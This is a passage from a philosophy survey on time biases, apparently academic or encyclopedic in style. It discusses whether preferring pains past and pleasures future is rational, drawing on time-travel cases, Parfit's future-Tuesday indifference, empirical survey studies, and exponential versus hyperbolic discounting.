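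A presentist may answer that this afternoon's pain, though unreal now, is going to be real, while yesterday's is not. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, objects that to say a pain will be present is only to say that it is future, so the proposed reason restates the preference. Gal Yehezkel likewise objects that the idea of future events "moving closer to reality" means only that they will be closer to the present in the future, which is as trivial as saying that past events were closer to the present in the past. Defenders of the dynamic view therefore usually claim that future pain matters more as a basic fact about prudence. That may be true, but their view of time gives someone who already doubted it no new reason to accept it.

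Two other differences between past and future don't justify the bias any better. People can often control the future and never the past, yet a patient who knows he can't escape an operation still dreads it. The future may also be open, meaning that nothing yet settles what will happen. But that would give people reason to want their pains unsettled and their pleasures settled, and so to want their pleasures in the past, which is the opposite of the bias.

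### Pain in the Middle Ages

Karhu thinks the whole search is misdirected, because people don't care whether a pain lies in the world's past or future. He relies on Lewis's 1976 distinction between external time, the time of the world, and personal time, the order of events in a traveller's own life. Suppose you will step into a time machine tomorrow, arrive in 1350 and undergo ten hours of excruciating pain. The pain is in the world's past, and on the dynamic view it stopped being present more than six centuries ago. If being over is what matters, you should already be relieved. Karhu expects that you would dread it exactly as you would dread ten hours of pain tomorrow without time travel.

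In the reverse case, you suffered for ten hours in your youth and have since travelled back to the fourteenth century, where you now live. That pain is in the world's future but your own past, and Karhu finds that its being in the world's future makes him care very little more about it. In Podgorski's case, a patient can have one hour of surgery tomorrow, or travel back to the Middle Ages, where medicine is worse, and have two. Anyone who discounted whatever lies in the world's past should readily choose the medieval surgery, but that choice seems foolish.

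Kristie Miller independently developed a similar argument in a 2021 article that Karhu discusses, but she doubts that people are biased toward their personal future either. She imagines that someone can change yesterday for you. If you accept one unit of pain tomorrow, you will have had five units yesterday instead of seven. If a is the weight you give past pain relative to future pain, accepting has a value of −1 − 5a and refusing −7a, so you should accept if a is more than one half. Miller tentatively predicts that people would accept. Karhu would refuse, and says that to avoid an hour of intense pain he would readily give himself seven hours yesterday where there had been none, which implies a weight below one seventh.

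Karhu also gives a case about freezing for readers who distrust thought experiments about time travel. You will lie unconscious in a deep freeze for either a day or a hundred years, then wake to ten hours of pain. He predicts that almost everyone would be indifferent between the two, setting aside side effects such as losing your friends. This shows at most that nearness in external time doesn't matter, so it supports the conclusion about future bias only indirectly.

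These reactions are predictions by philosophers, and time travel may be impossible. Podgorski replies that people who believe in time travel can still reveal what they care about, but he allows that their reactions could be mistaken and that the bias toward the world's future could be the justified one. It would be odd for a defender of future bias to take that view, because the main evidence for the bias is that relief and dread seem reasonable. They seem just as reasonable in the time-travel cases when they follow the traveller's own life, so if the evidence counts in the hospital case, it should count in those cases too.

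### Caring about the person one will become

The time-travel cases suggest looking for a justification in a person's relations to herself at other times. Many of these relations can't justify a bias toward the future, because she has them to her past selves too. Podgorski points out that people share their beliefs, values and memories with their recent past selves about as much as with their near future ones. Acquaintance would even support caring more about the past, since a person knows her earlier self and may have reason to be grateful to her.

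Karhu argues that you have self-interested reason to care about later people whose mental states depend on yours, but no such reason to care about the earlier people on whose mental states yours depend. Suppose you learn that a freak event will vaporise you tonight, and that by pure chance an exact duplicate of you will then appear in your bed. This seems nearly as bad as dying. The duplicate will have your character and apparent memories, but they won't depend on yours, so his pleasures tomorrow are no comfort to you. Now suppose you learn instead that you are the duplicate, and that the person whose childhood you seem to remember vanished last night. Karhu thinks this news is unsettling but nowhere near as bad.

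Karhu concedes that the second reaction is itself a case of future bias, so he needs support from elsewhere. He finds it in an old puzzle about division. Surgeons transplant the two halves of Wholly's brain into two bodies, and the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both remember Wholly's life and share his character. The argument has three steps:

1. Before the operation, Wholly has full self-interested reason to care about what happens to Lefty, and likewise to Righty.
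2. If one person has full reason of this kind to care about another, he should give the other's self-interested concerns about as much weight as the other should.
3. Suppose now that the relation also runs backwards, from Lefty to Wholly. Then Lefty should share Wholly's concerns, one of which is Righty's pain, and so should mind Righty's coming agony about as much as his own.

That is absurd, because if Lefty learns that one of the two is about to suffer, Lefty has every selfish reason to hope it is Righty. Karhu therefore gives up the assumption that the relation runs backwards.

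A neutralist could reject step 2. Temporal neutrality requires Lefty to care about the pains that Wholly *felt*, but it doesn't obviously require him to care about everything Wholly had a stake in, including the fate of people who branched off later. Karhu thinks it would be strange to be fully concerned for someone but not about what that person rightly fears. That principle sounds natural when the two people are looking ahead together, but much less natural when one of them is looking back.

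Podgorski raises a more basic objection by asking why causing someone's mental states should be a reason to care about him when having one's own caused by him is not. My mental states cause my future self's, just as my past self's caused mine. A teacher shapes her students' beliefs, and her own teachers shaped hers, but she has no evident reason to favour her students' interests over her teachers'. Podgorski admits that the link between stages of one life is far more intimate. Even so, Karhu has at best identified a difference between past and future selves. The puzzle about division, if it works, shows that concern is lopsided but doesn't explain why.

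The proposal also implies that past pain should count for nothing, because self-interested concern never extends to the past. But most people in the surveys give past experiences some weight. Karhu suggests that they may sympathize with their past selves, as they would with a friend, or that self-interested concern does extend to the past, but only weakly.

It does explain why people might be future-biased for themselves and neutral for others. Suppose Amy had five hours of pain yesterday and faces five more tomorrow, while Betty faces four hours later today and five tomorrow. One dose of a drug can spare one of them an hour of tomorrow's pain. Karhu suspects that almost everyone would give it to Amy, whose total is ten hours to Betty's nine. If other people's past pain didn't count, Betty would be much worse off, with nine hours ahead of her to Amy's five. On Karhu's view, the two attitudes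 don't conflict, because a person has a special relation to her own future that she lacks to her own past, but has no such relation to any part of Amy's or Betty's life.

Antti Kauppinen (2018) offers a more modest defence. He argues that future-biased preferences are rational because they normally have no effect on what anyone does, and that they stop being permissible when they would affect a choice. Samuel Scheffler (2021) also defends future bias, and Karhu lists him with Hare, Dale Dorsey and Christian Tarsney as answering the charge that future-biased people would choose badly.

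### Why people have the bias

Hume remarked that since no action can alter the past, it is not strange that the past never determines the will. *Future bias in action* notes that this remark, which philosophers often cite as his explanation of future bias, is only about the will. Hume then said that the question about the passions was still open.

One way to extend his remark to feelings is to appeal to evolution. Animals that tried to secure future food and avoid future injury left more offspring, but trying to improve the past would have gained them nothing. James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke (2002), and later Christopher Suhler and Callender (2012), argued that selection therefore favoured stronger feelings about future pleasures and pains than about past ones. If the result is a fixed disposition, it should persist even in someone who believes that she can change the past. Similarly, people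 dislike the taste of grass because it has little food value for them, but telling them that a particular grass was nutritious wouldn't make it taste better.

The other possibility is that people discount whatever they believe they can't affect. If so, someone who thought she could change her past would start to care about it. To separate the two explanations, *Future bias in action* asked participants to imagine that aliens called the Predictors have abducted them and given them so many painful electric shocks that they have lost count. Before letting them go, the Predictors offer them one last shock. One of the aliens will then travel back a week and report the answer. If the participant accepts, there will have been 10,000 earlier shocks. If he refuses, there will have been 10,001 in one version and 10,100 in the other. In two further versions, the participant has no choice and can only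 hope to be on one schedule or the other. Some participants said what they would choose or hope for, and others said what it would be better to choose or prefer. The table gives the percentage who favoured having no shock still to come.

| Question | One extra past shock against one future shock | 100 extra past shocks against one future shock |
|---|---|---|
| Which schedule would you hope for? | 76.2% | 69.0% |
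| Which would you choose? | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Which schedule is it better to be on? | 83.7% | 66.3% |
| Which choice is better? | 64.9% | 40.2% |

People were clearly less future-biased when they could affect the past, which we wouldn't expect if the bias were a fixed disposition. The results go against both Dorsey's claim that such control would make little difference and Kauppinen's claim that people are neutral when they actively choose. The researchers tentatively conclude that beliefs about control explain part of the bias and something else explains the rest.

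Even that may be a little generous. If control makes the past matter, people who have it should care how much past pain is at stake. Participants' judgments of which choice was better did depend on the amount, but the share who said they would refuse the last shock was the same whether refusing meant one more earlier shock or a hundred more. Taken literally, refusing one future shock in exchange for a hundred past ones implies giving past pain less than 0.01 of the weight of future pain. More probably, a hundred shocks seemed negligible on top of ten thousand. The study also analysed only 743 of the 1,462 US residents it recruited, mostly because the others failed a question that checked their attention and understanding.

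Belief in the passage of time is a rival explanation, and one that Prior's followers would welcome. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2021) tested it with the story of the astronaut and his favourite or most disliked meal. In one version the astronaut has discovered that time really passes and that tomorrow's meal is "growing ever closer". In the other he has discovered that events are laid out in space-time, with none singled out as present. Of the 131 people who imagined that time passes, 80 per cent were future-biased, against 64 per cent of the 130 who imagined that it doesn't. The future-biased people in the first group also had slightly stronger preferences, averaging 5.94 on a seven-point scale against 5.35 in the second.

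Participants then said how likely they thought it was that our universe is like the one in the story. If belief in the passage of time caused the bias, the preference should have varied with these answers, but the researchers found no such effect. They suggest that the first story strengthened the preference because its description of meals drawing nearer and receding produced a feeling of movement or a livelier anticipation, not because of any belief. The null result is not strong evidence that belief has no effect, however, because the study kept only 261 of its 694 recruits, and those who read about static time were excluded unless they agreed that August 2090 is not objectively in the future of June 2090.

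The idea that feelings of movement matter fits a third explanation, which Ramos, Caruso and Van Boven (2022) proposed and Caruso, Latham and Miller describe in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* Future events seem to be approaching, while past ones seem to be receding. Future events also seem less certain and easier to control. All three differences draw attention or emotion to the future, and people value things more when they attend to them and feel strongly about them.

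Caruso, Latham and Miller warn that this explains how people value events, as when they award more pay for future work, and that the preference for past pain may be a separate phenomenon. In the original experiments on pay, the difference disappeared when the same people saw the past and future versions side by side, perhaps because they thought it unjustified once they noticed it. In the Predictors study, by contrast, people compared two schedules directly, and large majorities judged it better to have the pain in the past. Caruso, Latham and Miller also tested whether encouraging people to imagine the events in detail would make the two patterns match, and found no evidence that it did.

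### Does explaining the bias discredit it?

*Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* uses an example to show why the causes of a preference might matter. If someone prefers to sleep with garlic around her neck because she fears vampires, her preference is only as reasonable as her fear. Similarly, if people were future-biased because they believed that time passes, the bias would be appropriate only if time does pass and its passing is a reason to care less about the past. The second condition is harder to meet, as the discussion of theories of time showed.

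Philosophers disagree about what follows if lack of control causes the bias. According to Caruso, Latham and Miller, those who accept this explanation often conclude that it undermines the bias. "Future bias in action" argues instead that people who care more about the past when they can affect it are responding to a reason. Not minding what one can't change seems more sensible than minding things less because they are earlier, but the same policy would apply to an unavoidable operation this afternoon, and few people can face one with indifference. The researchers propose a follow-up in which participants can't affect their future. Unless people also care less about the future in that case, lack of control can justify at most part of the bias.

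An evolved and inflexible disposition would give the bias no such support. People inherited a liking for fat and sugar from ancestors who were short of food, and they don't take the liking as evidence about what they should eat. But an evolutionary origin wouldn't refute the bias either. A permissivist, who thinks that reason neither requires nor forbids basic preferences, can compare it to a preference for apples that began with a hallucination of a delicious apple. Nobody would call a person irrational for choosing an apple because of that preference. So an evolutionary explanation mainly threatens the stronger view that reason requires future bias. That view relies on the intuition that neutrality about one's own pain would be bizarre, and selection would have produced this intuition whether or not it was true.

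### The case for present bias

The theories of time that give no reason to treat past and future pain differently do give a way to distinguish both from present pain. For a presentist, only present pain exists. On the spotlight theory, only present pain is in the spotlight. On the growing and shrinking block theories, only present pain is being felt if the rest of the block is dead. Philosophers usually ignore present bias or treat it as an extreme case of near bias. Podgorski thinks it plausible to care more about experiences that are real and felt, and concludes that present bias should be taken more seriously.

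One reply to the argument is that every pain is present when it happens. Tomorrow's pain isn't hurting anyone now, but it will hurt just as much as today's, and a person deciding whether to put off a visit to the dentist seems to need no other fact. The time-travel cases are also a problem for the argument if people care about their place in their own lives rather than in the world's history.

Whether or not presentism could justify present bias, believing in it doesn't seem to cause the bias. *There's No Time Like the Present* describes a study in which the astronaut discovers either that only the present exists or that all times do. The researchers recruited 934 people and kept the answers of 303. About half of those 303 were present-biased, meaning that they wanted a favourite meal to be arriving now or a disliked one not to be. The proportion didn't differ reliably between the two stories,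 or with what participants believed about the actual universe. Seventy-one people preferred their favourite meal *not* to be arriving now, perhaps because they wanted to look forward to it. Only about half of the same sample were future-biased, a smaller proportion than in either version of the passage study, and this is a reason not to rely heavily on these figures.

Present bias wouldn't justify Parfit's patient in hoping that his operation is already over. If an hour of pain counts fully now and half as much at any other time, ten hours yesterday have a value of −5 and one hour this afternoon has a value of −0.5, so he should hope that the operation is still to come. Present bias also doesn't fit the relief that Prior described. A present-biased dental patient would be glad after her treatment that the drill wasn't running, but she would have been just as glad of that in the waiting room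 beforehand.

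## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, and the charge of arbitrariness

Neither theories of time nor a person's relation to her later selves clearly justifies future bias. That counts against the bias only if a preference needs a justification. Parfit thought that some preferences are irrational even when the person who has them makes no mistake about the facts. His example in *Reasons and Persons* is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild pain next Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as anyone would.

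Suppose the agony has a value of −10 and the mild pain a value of −1. On Monday he counts the agony as 0, so he chooses it over the mild pain. On Tuesday he counts it as −10 and wishes he had chosen the mild pain on Wednesday. He has learned nothing new, so a critic could object to this dynamic inconsistency without having any view about Tuesdays.

Podgorski removes the complication with the example of a man called Garfield, who especially hates pain on Mondays, whether past, present or future. Pain feels the same to him every day. Yet he would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic next Monday. He is also relieved to learn that a painful childhood accident, which he had forgotten, happened on a Tuesday rather than a Monday.

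Garfield's preference depends on which day of the week the pain falls, not on what day it is now. Suppose he gives pain on Mondays a weight of 20 and pain on other days a weight of 1. An operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic would cause 10 units of pain, and one on Monday with anaesthetic would cause 1. He therefore values the Tuesday operation at −10 and the Monday operation at −20, and he assigns them the same values on the Sunday before, on the Monday itself and ten years later. He never regrets his choice or tries to undo it, so if he is irrational, it is not because his preferences are inconsistent over time.

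Podgorski thinks a critic who has only arguments about people who change their rankings must accept Garfield's preference, because those arguments don't apply to him. But Podgorski also thinks an argument that does apply to Garfield probably applies to near bias and future bias too, in which case the critic may not need the arguments about changing rankings.

### The argument from arbitrariness

Parfit complained that concern of this kind depends on a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line". He also objected that it doesn't depend on anything intrinsic to the pain. The second complaint is weak, as Podgorski points out, because a parent who minds her own child's pain more than a stranger's isn't responding to anything intrinsic to the pain either. That leaves the charge of arbitrariness, which Sullivan developed in her book *Time Biases* (2018) as an argument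 against centered biases. Podgorski adapts it to Garfield:

1. At any given time, a rational person's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences.
2. The date of an experience is an arbitrary difference.
3. Garfield's preferences are sensitive to the date of an experience.
4. So Garfield's preferences are irrational.

The version of the argument about near bias replaces the date with whether the experience comes soon or much later, and the version about future bias replaces it with whether the experience is past or future. The third premise is true by definition in each version, so the dispute is about the other two.

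In this argument, a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla normally enjoy chocolate more, and greater enjoyment is a reason, so the first premise doesn't count against them. Garfield has no such reason, since Monday's pains feel no worse to him.

The definition makes arbitrariness depend on what reasons there are, not on what anyone believes about them. Someone who drinks poison because he reasonably believes it is water isn't irrational, so perhaps someone who reasonably believes that Mondays matter isn't either. A neutralist can avoid this problem by restricting the argument to people who know all the facts, including the facts about reasons.

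### Do basic desires need reasons?

Hume would reject the first premise. In his best-known example, a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not being unreasonable. On this view, nobody needs a reason for what she wants for its own sake. Humeans can still criticize a desire that rests on a false belief, conflicts with the person's other preferences, or wouldn't survive careful reflection. But Garfield has no false beliefs about pain, his preferences fit together, and we can stipulate that he has reflected on them at length.

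Sullivan calls the first premise an "elementary requirement of consistency and coherence", and if she is right, a Humean should accept it. Podgorski disagrees. Someone's preferences conflict if they prefer apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but not if they simply prefer apples to oranges for no reason. The premise requires a justification for each preference, which is different from requiring coherence and more controversial. Podgorski seems right about this, so neutralists can't present the argument as a matter of logic.

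A less radical reply is that there are reasons for some desires, but not every desire needs one. Lowry and Peterson hold that some grounds for a desire are rationally neutral, counting neither for it nor against it, and that a person may have a desire on such grounds. Similarly, an action is morally permissible if there is no moral reason for or against it.

One can also accept the first premise and reject the second, because Garfield's desire may itself give him a reason. According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Garfield wants his pains to fall on days other than Monday, so it is in one way better for him if they do, and he has reason to want what is better for him. Defenders of the theory often count only some desires, such as those about one's own life, those one knows to be satisfied, or those one would keep if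 fully informed, but Garfield's desire can meet all of these restrictions.

This looks circular, since his original preference can't rest on a reason that exists only because he has the preference. Podgorski suggests a second step, in which Garfield notices that satisfying his arbitrary preference would be good for him and comes to prefer pain on Tuesday for that reason. This new preference isn't arbitrary. But if he then lost the original one, he would also lose his reason for the new one, unless the new preference can support itself. So it seems that he must keep the arbitrary preference for the new one to remain reasonable.

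The argument from arbitrariness therefore also requires that rational people want what is valuable and that wanting something doesn't make it valuable. Many philosophers deny one or the other. But Parfit thought indifference to future Tuesdays was so clearly irrational that we should reject any theory of reasons that implies otherwise.

### Street's defence of indifference to Tuesdays

Sharon Street denied that this is clear in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". Richard Chappell, in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), reports that she considers two versions of the man. In one, he is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, so his preferences change at midnight when Tuesday begins. Before then, he arranges to suffer on Tuesday if that spares him some lesser pain on other days, and when Tuesday comes he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost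 as if another person took over his body once a week. If his behaviour seems wrong, that may be because he is imposing suffering on someone who objects to it.

In the other version, he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street imagines such a person, Indy, who goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He stays calm and doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so it no longer seems irrational for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

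Chappell replies that Indy isn't responding to the day of the week. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His experience is different on Tuesdays, and anyone might prefer to have pains when they cause no suffering. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need someone whose psychology is the same all week and who treats Tuesdays differently because they are Tuesdays.

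Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice. A machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain, or it can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

Indy is evidently a poor example of what Parfit had in mind. But Chappell's conclusion that the pure case is as irrational as ever relies on intuition, which a permissivist needn't share. She can say that the man who chooses Tuesday is very strange but has made no mistake. While the machine is running he will want it to stop, but only because he is wrong about what day it is. By Hume's standard, that wish is defective because it rests on a false belief, while his indifference is not defective. A permissivist has to accept this result,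 and some readers will think it a good reason to give up Hume's standard.

### What prudence adds

A second argument, which Brink and Sullivan have defended in different forms, says that time-biased people want what is worse for them. Podgorski gives a simple version:

1. Rationality requires people to prefer outcomes that are in their overall self-interest to outcomes that are not.
2. People with a time bias sometimes prefer outcomes that are not in their overall self-interest.
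3. So time bias is irrational.

Garfield chooses ten units of pain over one. A near-biased person may take a small pleasure today instead of a larger one next year, and Parfit's hospital patient hopes he has already had nine extra hours of pain. The second premise applies to the patient only if his overall interest includes his past. A defender of future bias may answer that the patient properly cares only about the part of his life still to come.

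The first premise is too strong in any case. It implies that a person is at fault when she gives up some of her own comfort for a friend or to finish a painting. A weaker premise would require people only to give their own well-being some weight. Garfield can meet that requirement, because he can care about his well-being and separately want to avoid pain on Mondays.

To rule out the extra desire, the neutralist has to show that it is irrational to care about the date of a pain for its own sake. The argument from arbitrariness is supposed to show this, and if it succeeds, Garfield is irrational whether or not prudence is a requirement. If it fails, prudence alone doesn't exclude the desire. Podgorski therefore thinks the argument from prudence adds little.

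Some neutralists speak instead of *prudential* rationality. Sullivan says it governs what people should prefer given their self-interest, and Brink says it requires them to promote their own overall good. This makes the first premise close to true by definition, but it also weakens the conclusion. Podgorski observes that one could just as easily define "Monday-prudential rationality", which tells people what to prefer given a special concern for Mondays. Garfield does very well by that standard, but no one thinks this vindicates him. A neutralist has to explain why the prudential standard has real authority and the Monday standard has none. She also has to explain why nothing else a person may reasonably care about can outweigh prudence in Garfield's case, as love or art sometimes can in other cases.

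### Can anyone judge future bias at all?

The arguments so far assume that a future-biased preference is the kind of attitude that can be rational or irrational. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, denies this. She imagines a magician who offers either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. Most people would choose the future holiday, and she asks what they have in mind when they compare the two. Her argument, slightly simplified, is this:

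1. We can judge a preference rational or irrational only if the person could adequately represent both alternatives and compare their value to her on that basis.
2. To represent the past holiday adequately for this purpose, she must represent it as past, since a future-biased person prefers the other holiday because of when it occurs.
3. She must also represent it as present, since she can tell how pleasant it is only by imagining it from the inside, as it happens.
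4. No one can coherently represent the same experience as both past and present.
5. So we can't judge the preference rational or irrational.

Phillips considers three ways around the problem. You could compare two whole lives, one with each holiday, but then nothing is past or future. You could stay at your actual place in time, but your past has no such holiday in it. Or you could imagine being at the present moment in a life where the holiday has already happened. Then you are likely to imagine only a pleasant memory, which she calls the memory mistake. It is a mistake because the magician is offering a holiday, which you might have had without remembering it. If you correct the mistake by imagining the holiday itself, you are imagining it as present again.

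The third premise is the most doubtful. Someone who remembers a real operation can recall from the inside how it felt while knowing that it is over. She doesn't seem to contradict herself, because she imagines the pain as it felt then and uses a separate thought to place it in the past. If people can do this with their actual past, it is unclear why they can't do it with a past they imagine. Phillips would answer that the two thoughts must form a single representation of the alternative, but comparing the value of two things doesn't obviously require that. She allows that the best response to her argument may be to reject her conditions on representation.

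If her argument works, people who think near bias is irrational no longer face the old difficulty of explaining why future bias is rational, because it is neither. But her argument might also protect near bias from criticism, if near bias is also a preference based on timing. She therefore suggests defining near bias by what people do. A near-biased person acts to bring about the lesser pleasure because it is nearer, and we can criticize that action without knowing how the person represented the alternatives. Future bias can't be defined this way as long as nobody can choose between a past pleasure and a future one.

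### Must near bias and future bias stand or fall together?

Neutralists condemn both near bias and future bias as arbitrary. They argue that if timing alone can't make next year's pain matter less than today's, it can't make yesterday's pain matter less than tomorrow's. Defenders of the hybrid view condemn only near bias.

The argument from arbitrariness doesn't by itself refute the hybrid view, because its second premise is a different claim in each version. One can consistently hold that we have reason to mind a pain less because it is over, but not because it is a year away. Neutralists ask why a pain's being over is a reason, and the answers from the metaphysics of time and from Karhu's one-way relation between selves are open to serious objections. A hybrid theorist may reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that few people could explain why a pain's severity matters. But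 a near-biased person could say the same about nearness, and Garfield about Mondays. The hybrid theorist would then have to rely on the intuition that relief at a past pain is reasonable and that impatience and hatred of Mondays are not.

It is unclear how widely people share this intuition. Latham, Miller and Norton (2023), in *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, say they know of no survey of this question. They note that many economists don't consider near bias irrational, as long as the discount rate doesn't leave a person open to exploitation, and that some philosophers reject both near bias and future bias.

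The researchers suspect that philosophers have found the hybrid view plausible partly because they assumed that the two biases have separate causes. To test this assumption, the researchers told people the story of the astronaut and his favourite or most disliked meal. They added that the food dispenser had never failed in more than 10,000 voyages, so a future meal was as certain as a past one, and that it adjusted to any change in the astronaut's tastes. Participants said whether they would prefer the meal tomorrow or in a year, and whether they would prefer it yesterday or tomorrow. The researchers recruited 460 US residents and analysed the answers of 215, after excluding the rest for missing answers or failed checks.

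| Preference | Favourite meal | Most disliked meal |
|---|---|---|
| Near-biased | 57.1% | 33.3% |
| Prefers the opposite order (good meal late, bad meal soon) | 23.5% | 49.0% |
| No preference between tomorrow and next year | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| Future-biased | 77.3% | 72.9% |

People with one bias were more likely to have the other. The association was 0.36 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The strengths of the two preferences were only weakly correlated, at about 0.22 for favourite meals and 0.24 for disliked ones, so differences in one account for roughly a twentieth of the variation in the other. Latham, Miller and Norton infer that some factor partly explains both biases, and they build an argument on this:

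1. If the same factor partly explains both biases, it makes the same contribution to the rationality of each.
2. Every factor that anyone has proposed to explain one bias could also explain the other.
3. So either the two biases are equally rational, or some unknown factor explains only one of them, or some known factor that could explain both in fact explains only one.
4. We have no reason to believe that a known factor works on only one bias, or that an unknown one would make a difference to rationality.
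5. So we have reason to think that the two biases are equally rational.

Lack of control illustrates the first two premises. People can't control the past at all, and they have less control over the distant future than over tomorrow. For example, it is harder to make sure that you will be hungry on a particular morning in thirty years than tomorrow morning. If having no control justifies ignoring the past, having little control should justify caring somewhat less about the distant future. Similarly, if people want pleasures ahead of them because future events seem to be approaching, the same feeling could make them want those pleasures to arrive soon.

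Latham, Miller and Norton admit that some reasons could support one bias without the other. If people had reason to care less about selves who are psychologically more distant from them, that would support near bias but not future bias, which is the reverse of the hybrid view. Karhu's proposal would support the hybrid view, but they think he needs independent evidence for it. They claim only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who treat the biases differently.

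They overstate how well the data support their argument. Both questions offered the meal tomorrow as one of the options, so anyone with a strong feeling about tomorrow's meal would tend to show both biases. For disliked meals, 72.9 per cent of participants were future-biased and only 33.3 per cent were near-biased, so at least 39.6 per cent were future-biased without being near-biased. Many of them presumably wanted to get the meal over with, which makes good sense for someone who looks forward to relief. A hybrid theorist could cite these people as evidence that caring whether a pain is over is a different attitude from caring how soon it comes.

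He could also object that causes are irrelevant. Near bias makes people worse off because they act on it, whereas no one can act on a preference about the past. Latham, Miller and Norton reply that this makes the rationality of a preference depend on luck. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples doesn't become rational because nobody is there to exploit her. The objection also assumes that future bias never affects choices about the future, which Dougherty and others dispute.

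If near bias and future bias have the same rational status, both may be permissible. Someone confident that the hospital patient is permitted to hope he has already had the longer operation can conclude that near bias is permissible too, and Parfit used the comparison this way against the Self-interest Theory. But if she defends both biases on Hume's ground that basic desires need no reasons, she must also accept Garfield's hatred of Mondays as permissible.

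## A smaller reward soon or a larger one later

Near bias affects what people do, whereas future bias normally doesn't. People take the sooner of two pleasures or put off a pain, and they often wish later that they hadn't. Critics can therefore point out that some near-biased people end up with less of what they themselves want, whichever day's desires we use to judge the result. Even a follower of Hume, who thinks basic desires need no reasons, has to take this argument seriously.

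Suppose a woman can have 6 units of pleasure on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. She gives a pleasure full weight if it comes today, half weight if it comes tomorrow and one-third weight if it comes the day after. Both pleasures are certain, and she will enjoy each as much as she expects.

| | 6 on Tuesday | 10 on Wednesday | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 6 × 1/2 = 3 | 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 | 10 on Wednesday |
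| On Tuesday | 6 × 1 = 6 | 10 × 1/2 = 5 | 6 on Tuesday |

Her ranking reverses overnight, though she has learned nothing and her time weights are the same. Dougherty's surgery patient was dynamically inconsistent in the same way, but this woman can act on both her rankings.

### Two small fees

Suppose she starts with a ticket for Tuesday's pleasure. On Monday a dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket for Wednesday's, for a fee that reduces her pleasure by 0.1 units when she pays it. She accepts because on Monday she values Wednesday's pleasure at 3.33 and Tuesday's at 3, and the difference is larger than the fee's effect. On Tuesday he offers to reverse the exchange for the same fee. She accepts again because she now values Tuesday's pleasure at 6 and Wednesday's at 5. She has paid two fees and has the ticket she started with.

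By Monday's weights, the two deals leave her with 3 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 2.85, when she could have had 3 by refusing both. By Tuesday's weights she has at most 5.9, when she could have had 6. The dealer could have charged nearly 0.33 on Monday and nearly 1 on Tuesday.

A person is exploitable if she is disposed to accept a series of offers that leaves her worse off, by her own standards, at every time. By Wednesday both fees are past, so an absolutely future-biased woman would no longer mind them, but she is not glad on any day to have paid both. Podgorski points out that this differs from the loss in a single near-biased choice. Someone who takes 6 units today instead of 10 tomorrow gets less pleasure overall, but she can say that she prefers it that way.

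### Why exponential weights never reverse

If the third weight is 1/4 instead of 1/3, the weight halves with each day. On Monday she then values Tuesday's pleasure at 3 and Wednesday's at 2.5, and on Tuesday she values them at 6 and 5, so she prefers Tuesday's pleasure on both days. If the weight instead falls by a third each day, the values are 4 and 4.44 on Monday and 6 and 6.67 on Tuesday, so she prefers Wednesday's pleasure on both days.

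Weights like these are exponential. If the weight on a pleasure d days away is k^d, she values the two pleasures at 6k^d and 10k^(d+1) when Tuesday is d days away. Their ratio is 6/(10k), which does not depend on d. So whatever day it is, she prefers the 10 if k is greater than 0.6 and the 6 if k is less.

Her original weights fall to 1/2 of their value between today and tomorrow, but only to 2/3 between tomorrow and the day after. The ratio of the two pleasures, 0.6, lies between 1/2 and 2/3, so she prefers Wednesday's pleasure on Monday but Tuesday's pleasure on Tuesday. Whenever weights fall by different proportions at different delays, some pair of rewards has a ratio between those proportions, and the ranking of that pair will reverse as the rewards get closer.

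Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the corresponding result for a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. Her best plan today makes an extra unit of consumption worth the same at every date after discounting, because otherwise she could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. The undiscounted value of an extra unit must therefore rise over time at the same rate as the time weight falls. When she plans again next week, every remaining date is closer, so the weights come from an earlier part of her discount curve. The old plan is still the best one only if the curve falls at the same rate there. For this to hold whenever she replans, the rate must be constant, which is true only of exponential weights.

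Three formulas are common in this literature, with d again the delay:

- Exponential: w(d) = k^d, with k between 0 and 1.
- Hyperbolic: w(d) = 1/(1 + αd), with α greater than 0. Some versions raise the denominator to a power.
- Quasi-hyperbolic: w(0) = 1, and w(d) = βδ^d for every later day, with β and δ between 0 and 1. The economist David Laibson brought this formula into wide use in 1997.

The table gives the weights for k = 1/2, for α = 1, and for β = 3/4 with δ = 2/3.

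| Curve | Today | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

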